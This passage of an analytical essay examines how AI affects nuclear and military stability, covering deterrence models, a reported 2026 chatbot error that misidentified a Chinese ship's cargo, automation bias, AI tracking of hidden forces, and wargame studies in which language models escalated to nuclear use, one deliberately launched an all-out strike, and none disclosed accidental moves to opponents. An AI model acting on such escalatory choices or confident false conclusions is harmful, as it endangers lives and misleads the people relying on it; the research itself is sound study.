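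In this model, a side that waits can always avoid war by giving up land. Baliga and Sjöström point out in a footnote that if players instead feared a surprise attack that led directly to war, expecting aggression could make each side more aggressive even when war was very costly. The owner of an exposed nuclear force is in that position, because it would have no chance to concede before the missiles landed.

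In the model, a defence system reduces the damage its owner would suffer in a war, which can have two effects. It can make the owner readier to challenge others, and it can make the owner less willing to concede, so that others gain less by challenging it. If the game is like chicken, either effect makes the opponent back off, and a government has a reason to buy more defence than it needs for protection alone. If aggression provokes more aggression, the result depends on how bad war would be for the owner. An owner that would have given up everything rather than fight becomes more threatening once it has defences. Its opponent becomes frightened and more aggressive, so the owner does better to buy less. An owner that was already willing to fight for part of its territory mainly becomes a less attractive target, so defences still help it.

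These predictions concern whether a shield benefits its owner, whereas Chassang and Padró i Miquel ask whether peace survives. A shield can benefit its owner without preserving peace, or the reverse. A very powerful defence could also change the game. If it made war much less harmful, it could turn a contest like chicken into one in which threats provoke attacks and reassurance works better. If it mainly removed the advantage of moving first, it would have the opposite effect.

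## AI in military warning and command

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it.

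According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and drew the wrong conclusion. The analyst used AI to write it up in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

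Officials who remain unnamed caught the error only once the aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer Agence France-Presse either. The story therefore rests on four anonymous sources. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators soon demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations.

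One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. The false alarm was about cargo, and nobody thought China was about to attack, so nobody had a reason to preempt. The United States had made a very similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when it accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. That mistake led only to a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection, but several more things would have had to go wrong before the United States and China were fighting.

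AI could still help cause a preemptive attack by changing how often warnings are false, leaving people less time to check them, or helping one side find the missiles and submarines the other needs to retaliate. The ship incident is evidence about false warnings and how people check them, but not about whether nuclear forces can stay hidden.

### More or fewer false alarms

Software can compare radar, satellite and signals data faster than a team of officers, and it might learn what an adversary's exercises normally look like. During the American false alarm of November 1979, officers took about six minutes to establish that no other sensor had detected a missile, a check that a program could probably do in seconds.

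But developers have no real nuclear missile attacks to train such a program on, so they have to use simulations and test launches. A harmless event that resembles nothing in the training data may confuse the program. Sunlight reflected from clouds seems to have caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. A language model can also present a false conclusion in the same confident prose as a true one, whereas a radar operator can often see that a blip is doubtful.

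Most alarms from even an accurate program will be false if what it detects is rare. Suppose 10 ships in 100,000 carry weapons components, and a program identifies nine of them.

| Innocent ships wrongly flagged | Guilty ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

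A program that wrongly flags one innocent ship in a thousand can be wrong about eleven of every twelve ships it flags, if real threats are rare enough. AI also makes it easier to check more ships. If analysts halve the error rate but check ten times as many ships, they get five times as many false alarms.

A nuclear force can guard against false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. If radar and satellites each give a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so together only once in a million. But if one AI program interprets the data from both, and once in 10,000 occasions makes a mistake that affects both readings, the sensors will appear to confirm a false attack about a hundred times as often. In the case of the Chinese ship, the finished report similarly looked like a professional judgement but came from the same kind of tool as the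 original error.

People also misread accurate data when no AI is involved. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because they believed it was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. A program that pointed out the discrepancy might have prevented the attack.

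AI could reduce false alarms if armed forces use it to check warnings against separate evidence, but it could increase false alarms if they use it to produce more warnings. A country with a better system may also set it to react to fainter signs of attack. In Schelling's model, this is how a moderately better detector can hurt both sides. Governments publish very little about how AI performs in nuclear warning, so the best evidence comes from conventional intelligence and targeting, where the United States has used AI heavily since the war with Iran began.

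### Less time for human review

If AI lets one side plan and launch an attack in an hour instead of a day, its opponent has to detect and respond to the attack faster too, and an obvious way to save time is to cut back on human review.

The American military's main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, combines data from more than 179 feeds and helps officers find targets. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson thinks they are losing the ability to check the basis for it. A hypothetical team of 50 officers, each spending ten hours a day on review, would have 30 minutes for each of 1,000 targets but only six minutes for each of 5,000.

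A missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026 killed more than 150 people, and critics quickly blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether commanders had used an optional extra stage of vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. These accounts are compatible with Manson's, because officers may be fully responsible for skipping a check even if a system that supplies five times as many targets makes them more likely to skip one.

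Extra time would solve only part of the problem, because people often don't check a machine even when they have time. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school, published in January 2026, in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found in February that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence in what they already believed. Such a chatbot could easily confirm an analyst's suspicion that a ship is smuggling.

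Most people in such studies have little at stake. Officers deciding whether to fire may be more careful, but the Patriot air-defence system's record in 2003 suggests that they are not always careful enough. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles or crews trusted false tracks. The crews had very little time to decide and had learned to rely on the system.

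Experience with AI may help people judge when to trust it, but a little experience can make their judgment worse. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Military training that teaches officers only how to operate a system could therefore leave them with just enough knowledge to trust it too much.

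AI can also give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If officers need ten of those minutes to assess the warning and a program cuts this to two, the president gains eight minutes to think or wait for more evidence. The benefit is smaller if officers had been using the ten minutes to catch mistakes, and it disappears if the government uses the faster assessment to launch earlier.

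### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

More accurate tracking could give a government reason to strike first even if no warning were ever wrong. In the calculation based on Glenn Kent's index, the risk of enemy attack that gave a government reason to strike first was about half as high when both sides' forces were exposed as when both were hidden. AI could expose forces by finding faint patterns in images, radio signals and sound that human analysts would miss or find too late.

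Mobile missiles are more likely to be put at risk, because their safety depends on how quickly the enemy's information goes out of date. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a nuclear warhead can destroy it from up to 3 kilometres away.

| Time between last sighting and explosion | How far the launcher can get | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|
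| 30 minutes | 20 km | About 44 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | About 11 |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 1 or 2 |

A program that shortened the delay from half an hour to five minutes would make the launcher a feasible target. In practice, the launcher may have to stay on roads, which helps the attacker, or it may be able to reach a tunnel.

The Chinese firm MizarVision says it located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war and can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company does not disclose its data sources or list its clients, and it has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Following a missile on its way to an exercise is also much easier than finding one that its crew is hiding in wartime. In 1991, the American-led coalition flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles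 without one confirmed kill of a launcher. Sensors have improved enormously since then, although decoys have also improved.

Submarines are even harder to find. Sound travels a long way through water but bends with temperature and depth, and a quiet submarine may be hardly louder than the sea around it. AI can help separate the two sounds, but only if a sensor has picked up the submarine. An attacker must also find every submarine at about the same time. If a country has four at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of locating each, its chance of locating all four is about 66%.

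| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

Even with a 90 percent chance of finding each of the four submarines, the attacker has about one chance in three of missing at least one, and a single submarine can destroy dozens of cities. This calculation treats each search as independent, but a new method that works against one submarine will probably work against others of the same type, so a breakthrough could expose all four almost at once.

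Missile submarines have been less safe than the theory of nuclear deterrence assumes. In the 1970s, American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines for weeks without the Soviet crews noticing. The United States did not attack, partly because it could not count on finding all of them and partly because the Soviet Union had many other missiles. This gives some reassurance that war need not follow when hidden forces become easier to find, at least if the country whose forces are exposed does not know it.

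AI also helps the side that is hiding its weapons. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may make deception easier and leave commanders less sure of what they see. A defender can use it to design decoys or plan movements that mislead the enemy's software. The attacker then has a list of possible launchers but no safe way to check it. For now, the doubts about finding every weapon seem stronger than the case for a reliable first strike against a large nuclear power. A small power with a few dozen mobile missiles and no submarines on patrol is much more vulnerable.

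### Second-strike forces and the pressure to automate

Horowitz argued in 2026 that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to automate in dangerous ways. A government that knows its submarines will survive can let people spend hours checking a warning, and it gains little from letting a machine launch. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes is more worrying, because it has a reason to let software judge the warning or to arrange for retaliation that can proceed without its leaders.

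Perimeter and Iran's standing orders of 2026 both came from that kind of fear. Better tracking could therefore cause false alarms indirectly. If one country uses AI to look for another's missiles, the other may put them on hair-trigger alert, which increases the risk that it will attack the searching country by mistake.

A state with secure nuclear forces will not necessarily wait until an attack is over before responding, as American plans in the late 1970s to launch missiles during an attack showed. States confident in their forces may also adopt AI for reasons unrelated to fear of losing them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, with AI helping in everything from campaign planning to strikes, according to Schuler. The United States has the most secure nuclear forces in the world, and it can want faster planning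 without fearing for them. Horowitz's argument is therefore more convincing about launch authority than about the use of AI in general.

Govind Pimpale argued in 2026 that a large lead in AI could endanger deterrence. This is consistent with Horowitz's argument, which concerns what states do while they are confident in their forces, because a large enough lead might end that confidence.

A leading country could combine better tracking with better missile defence. Suppose its rival has four submarines at sea with 80 warheads each. If the leader destroys three of the submarines and its shield stops 90 percent of the remaining 80 warheads, eight get through. With tracking alone, 80 would get through, and with the shield alone, 32 would. President Trump's proposed shield, the Golden Dome, depends heavily on AI, but many experts consider the plan fanciful, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer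 (2026). Even eight nuclear explosions would be the worst disaster in the leader's history, and the leader could not rehearse the attack to find out whether many more warheads would get through.

Those doubts are a good reason for a leading government not to strike. They reassure its rival less, because the rival cannot see how well the leader's software works and may assume the worst. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a small doubt about the other side was enough to make fear of a surprise attack matter. A country that is falling behind can respond safely by building more submarines or spreading out its missiles, but that takes years, whereas it can adopt a faster, riskier launch procedure in weeks.

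### When autonomous weapons react to each other

In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides respond to each other so fast that fighting escalates before anybody can stop it. He compared this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent before they recovered, all within roughly half an hour. A five-second trading halt in one important futures market helped end the fall, but opposing armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can suspend the fighting.

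In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis, each programmed to respond at once because the swarm that waits may lose most of its drones. A misread flash of sunlight or an unexpected movement could start an exchange of fire. Neither country could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because each would keep its software secret. The scenario is a small-scale case of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with a large first-strike advantage and almost no time for reassurance.

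Speed is dangerous here only if each reaction is larger than the last. If an action and its reply take two seconds, and each round of fighting is 20 percent more intense than the one before, the fighting is about 240 times as intense after a minute as at the start. If people decide on each reply and a round takes ten minutes, the same thirty rounds last five hours, and either government can call a halt in that time. But if each round is 20 percent less intense than the one before, the fighting dies out, and faster machines end it sooner. A defensive gun's response dies out in this way if it fires only at incoming missiles, because it stops when no missiles are left. Ships have carried guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980.

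A war game that RAND researchers described in 2020 gives some support to the warning. The players represented the United States, China, Japan and the Koreas, and had many autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. War games are useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but a single game cannot show how often it would.

Armed forces have since fielded some of the weapons these writers had in mind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it is uncertain whether the drones killed anyone this way. In Ukraine, both sides now use drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming has cut the operator's signal. More than three months into the war with Iran, speakers at a Council on Foreign Relations panel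 discussed new American autonomous weapons in use on the battlefield. Manson also told the Carnegie Endowment about a secret American programme to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons.

Most of these weapons attack people, vehicles or buildings and do not trade fire with enemy swarms. In Ukraine and Iran, governments had chosen war before these weapons were used, so neither case tests whether autonomous weapons could start one. A flash war is more likely to start in peacetime at a tense border or strait, where two navies keep uncrewed vessels near each other. No documented war has begun this way, but few countries have yet placed such forces so close together.

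### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later an American law made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

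The American promise of 2022 is broader than the 2024 agreement that China joined. It covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself, so it plausibly applies to the handling of warnings. The 2024 agreement mentions only the decision. A government could comply fully with it while software filtered the radar data, judged that an attack was under way and recommended a response. Russia is not part of either statement. The United States had also hoped to include a nuclear promise in a wider declaration on military AI in 2023, but dropped the clause from the final version.

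Such promises are as hard to verify as the agreements on warning systems that Schelling considered, because an inspector cannot easily tell how a program selects what a launch officer sees. The promises may still help inside each government by giving officials a reason to reject a dangerous design.

The commitments are looser for conventional weapons. American policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how much judgement is appropriate. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that commanders distinguish between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. That distinction will be harder to maintain as AI supplies more of what commanders know. On 1 May 2026 the US government announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced AI on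 classified networks, partly to help with decisions, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

A human was in control at every stage of the Chinese ship incident. An analyst chose the question and sent out the report, and officers ordered the aircraft into the air. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the language model misled people who were directly supervising it. People also stopped the operation, because somebody went back to the underlying intelligence. A useful commitment would therefore require checking the underlying intelligence before any use of force, along with evidence that has not passed through the same AI system. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

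## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officers who ask a language model to summarise intelligence may also ask it what to do next. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what three models would do in a simulated nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had each pair of models play six games as the leaders of rival states. Each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

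The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal to announce and an action to take. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

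The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. Whichever side went higher on the ladder gained territory that turn, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions, even alerts, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

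### Nuclear use in almost every game

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
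| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice to the top of the escalation ladder. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six games without a deadline, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all three models used them in nearly all the simulations.

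The 95 percent figure also depends on how Payne counted. It covers every choice from limited nuclear use upward, but two of the higher options are only threats, so a weapon may have gone off in slightly fewer games. The games were also long, with the two sides together making about 31 choices on average. If they had used nuclear weapons on only 2 percent of their choices, nearly half of the games would still have included at least one use. The actual rate was more than 4 percent.

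No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. The scoring gave them little reason to concede, since the side lower on the ladder lost territory.

### How the models read each other

When little was at stake, on the lower part of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but higher up it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor control, writing that Claude might be unable to manage its own escalation. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer because it often threatened more than it carried out. Gemini described its own reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

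These judgements were often accurate until the opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns while it lost ground. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would respond with conventional forces on turn 19, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out war.

The models handled accidents badly. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider revealing them, but no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression, though they might have done so even after an explanation. An accident that looks like an attack has much the same effect as a false alarm.

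The models wrote their reasoning before they chose, but this does not prove that the reasoning produced the choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as deteriorating but then held back.

### The warning of a first strike

One scenario comes close to a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Payne told each model that its opponent was preparing a massive preemptive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Payne also told them that the "side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Each model was therefore warned of an attack that the other had not yet chosen to make.

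Only a few games used this scenario, and the three models responded differently. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 on turn 4, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose that option. It wrote that the window for preemptive action was closing, a phrase from the briefing, and that GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row.

Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning to pre-crisis positions. It wrote that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on that intelligence could set off the exchange the action was meant to prevent. On turn 4 it described the crisis as a security dilemma and de-escalated again. Gemini also de-escalated, and Claude then gradually built up an advantage and won.

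Payne's instructions gave Claude reason to doubt the warning. The scenario described the warning as "high confidence", but the general profile of Claude's state described the state's intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. The models therefore had conflicting information about the warning's reliability, and Claude relied on the profile.

GPT-5.2 played the scenario twice and won once. It went as far as a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned one such warning into all-out war. In earlier rounds, when Payne did not enforce the deadline, it had received the same briefing but held back. Its results in the other scenarios also suggest that the deadline mattered more than the fear of attack.

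| Scenario | Deadline | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | None | Nuclear alert to demonstration blast | None |
| Rising and declining powers | None | Nuclear deployment to limited nuclear use | None |
| Contest for minerals | 15 turns | Limited nuclear use to several tactical strikes | Both |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | Threat against cities to final warning | Both |
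| Survival of the regime | 20 turns | Several tactical strikes to all-out war, by accident | One of two |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | Final warning to all-out war, by accident | One of two |

GPT-5.2 received no warning of an imminent attack in the standoff, yet it escalated almost as far as it did in the first-strike scenario. It also used nuclear weapons in a dispute over mining rights.

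The rules explain much of this. The side with more territory at the deadline won, so a model that was behind on the last turn was certain to lose if it did nothing, and there was no later turn in which it could suffer for escalating. It therefore had nothing to gain from peace, which makes this a case of a closing window rather than fear of attack. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the scenario.

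### Prone to strike or following the incentives

A model that is prone to strike would attack even when it had nothing to gain, while one that follows incentives would attack only when the stated payoffs favoured it. The first-strike scenario cannot be used to distinguish them, because Payne's briefing made an enemy attack nearly certain and described hesitation as fatal. Even a peaceful player would launch if they believed it. Claude's restraint is better evidence of its disposition than Gemini's attack is of Gemini's, because Claude held back against the briefing's advice.

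The scoring also rewarded escalation. The rules treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. A side that launched alone gained territory and could win, which removed much of the deterrent effect of a second-strike force.

Some of Payne's evidence for theories of war has a similar weakness. He reports that in every game between a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that the opportunity might not come again. But his scenario instructions already included this point, and Claude cited it.

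Payne anticipated the objection that his prompts had steered the models. He replied that some historical context helps models draw on their training, that each model played both states, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts. The last reply is the strongest, and it shows that the prompts did not fully determine the models' behavior. But prompts can make every model more aggressive and still leave large differences between them.

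*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some reason to think that this happened. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, placed AI players in a border dispute between nuclear states and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times and had the players write their own moves rather than pick from a menu, they could not tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's results.

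Another explanation is that the models learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This could explain why no model in Payne's games made a concession, but it does not easily explain why League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out.

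Payne's states also had no advisers, since a single model decided everything. Advisers might have questioned the warning, or they might have made things worse, as group discussion sometimes seemed to do in the button experiments. Panda and Reddie think wargames with human teams should be used to study this question, and that games between models can teach us about models but not about how people would behave.

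The models were also not the newest. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* objects that Payne called them frontier models even though Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 before GPT-5.2 came out. Payne concedes that newer versions may behave differently.

### Other models and other games

Worries about language models escalating conflicts go back to 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

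By contrast, models rarely chose nuclear use in a much larger study. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

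GPT-5.2 almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' questions, but it used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline in Payne's study. A game offers more chances to use them than a single question does, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2 rarely used them in Payne's games without a deadline, even though those games offered many chances too. Jensen and colleagues' questions also differed in having no opponent who escalated, no score and no final turn on which to lose.

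Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by adding sentences stating that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 points for DeepSeek's model, but it had no clear effect on five of the eight models. Which country the models advised made a bigger difference. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

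The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. A result from three games, such as Gemini's launch, could easily be different in a rerun.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nuclear weapons to only one of two countries, so that country had no nuclear attack to fear and could win at once by launching. Some of the nine models tested recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so calculation alone cannot explain those models' choices.

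The closest experiment to Schelling's game is Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each round, two models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a version of Claude Sonnet and a version of Gemini, and ran 80 games for each set of rules.

| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
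| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 43% |

Nearly all the attacks in the basic version came in the first round, before either player had done anything to provoke the other. GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst outcome, which sounds like fear. But Chupilkin had told the models that a successful surprise attack was the best outcome, better than peace, so they could also have attacked out of greed. Claude never attacked in the basic version, but all of its games ended in an attack when the players knew which round would be the last. Payne's deadlines had a similar effect.

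Messages helped mainly by preventing simultaneous attacks. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any player who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance. This would have removed the advantage of surprise, but nothing bound the players to keep such a promise.

### How people play

Payne ran no games with people, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under his rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national-security experts with language models playing the experts' roles in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the people, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed, but the game had no nuclear options.

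Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, who worked on that study and on Rivera's, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to The Decoder. LeMay was an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Like Panda and Reddie, Schneider and her team suspect the training data is the cause.

Schneider has also studied how people behave in a nuclear crisis. The Hoover Institution describes about one hundred sessions of her crisis game, with players from around the world, including business and technology executives. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about cyber weaknesses leads to preemption or restraint, and found that fear of such weaknesses created no immediate incentive to preempt. Players were less inclined to preempt than in the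 button experiments, probably because a wargame gives them more options than striking or waiting.

People may also worry less about a rival's AI than strategists expect. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national-security experience, and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players might respond differently now that they have seen what AI can do.

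### A test of reciprocal fear

None of these experiments measures reciprocal fear itself, because each changes several things at once or makes attack attractive for other reasons. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying whether it chooses its own goals and whether it picks moves from a menu. These runs would help identify what causes escalation, but they would not show how a model responds to the danger of being attacked.

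A better test would vary only the first-strike advantage and the reliability of the warning. The payoffs could be those of Schelling's simple game, with peace worth 100 points and a successful surprise attack worth 10, 50 or 80, so that the model would gain nothing by attacking a peaceful opponent. The model would first play against a program that attacks 5 percent of the time. It would have just received a warning from a sensor that detects nine out of ten attacks but also raises false alarms.

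Schelling's threshold for striking is then a 90, 50 or 20 percent chance that the other side is attacking.

| False alarms per 100 peaceful occasions | Chance that the warning is real | Surprise gains 10 | Surprise gains 50 | Surprise gains 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | Wait | Attack | Attack |
| 10 | 32% | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| 30 | 14% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

A model that follows the incentives would attack in three of the nine cases. A model prone to striking would also attack in many of the other six, and one strongly averse to violence would wait in all nine. As a further check, the experimenter could tell the model that the other side cannot attack, as in the version of the button game with only one working button.

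The next step would be to replace the program with a second copy of the model, which has its own sensor and still attacks by accident 5 percent of the time. If attacks became more common, the increase would come from what each copy expected the other to do. If Chassang and Padró i Miquel are right about small private doubts, the increase should be largest in the column for 80 points.

Because the models' answers vary so much, each case would need about 100 runs to measure the attack rate to within 10 percentage points. The experimenter should also repeat the test with a crisis described in words. Chupilkin avoided numerical payoffs partly because they may prompt a model to do arithmetic, and a model that calculates correctly from a table of points might still launch after reading in a briefing that hesitation means annihilation. People could also play the same nine cases to provide the human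 comparison that Payne's games lack.

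## AI-assisted cyber defence and the incentive to strike first

Language models have launched nuclear weapons only in games, but they already break into real computer networks and help defend them. Cyber weapons have an unusual weakness, because most depend on a flaw in the victim's systems that the victim can repair at any time, sometimes without knowing that an enemy was relying on it.

### Why cyber weapons favour the first mover

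An intruder needs a way into a network, such as a software flaw the owner has not noticed, a stolen password or a hidden program planted months earlier. A missile still works after the enemy learns that it exists, but this access lasts only as long as it stays secret, and even a routine update, or patch, can end it. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, compare secret access to the torpedoes that Japan had adapted for shallow harbours before Pearl Harbor. A government that expects war has a reason to use such a weapon before the enemy finds a way to counter it.

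Access also works best in a surprise attack, because a warned target can change its passwords, disconnect important machines and switch to backups. Suppose a state loses 50 points in a war, whoever starts it, but gains 40 from its access to the enemy's networks if it attacks by surprise. If it attacks now, it loses 10 points overall. If it waits, it loses nothing as long as peace lasts, but if the enemy attacks a week later, the access may be worth much less.

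| What happens to the access during the week | Value if war comes | Chance of war above which attacking now pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Never pays |
| 30% chance that a patch removes it | 28 | 45% |
| The enemy is on guard | 10 | 25% |
| Both | 7 | 23% |

With these numbers, the loss of surprise matters more than the risk of a patch, although patches get more attention.

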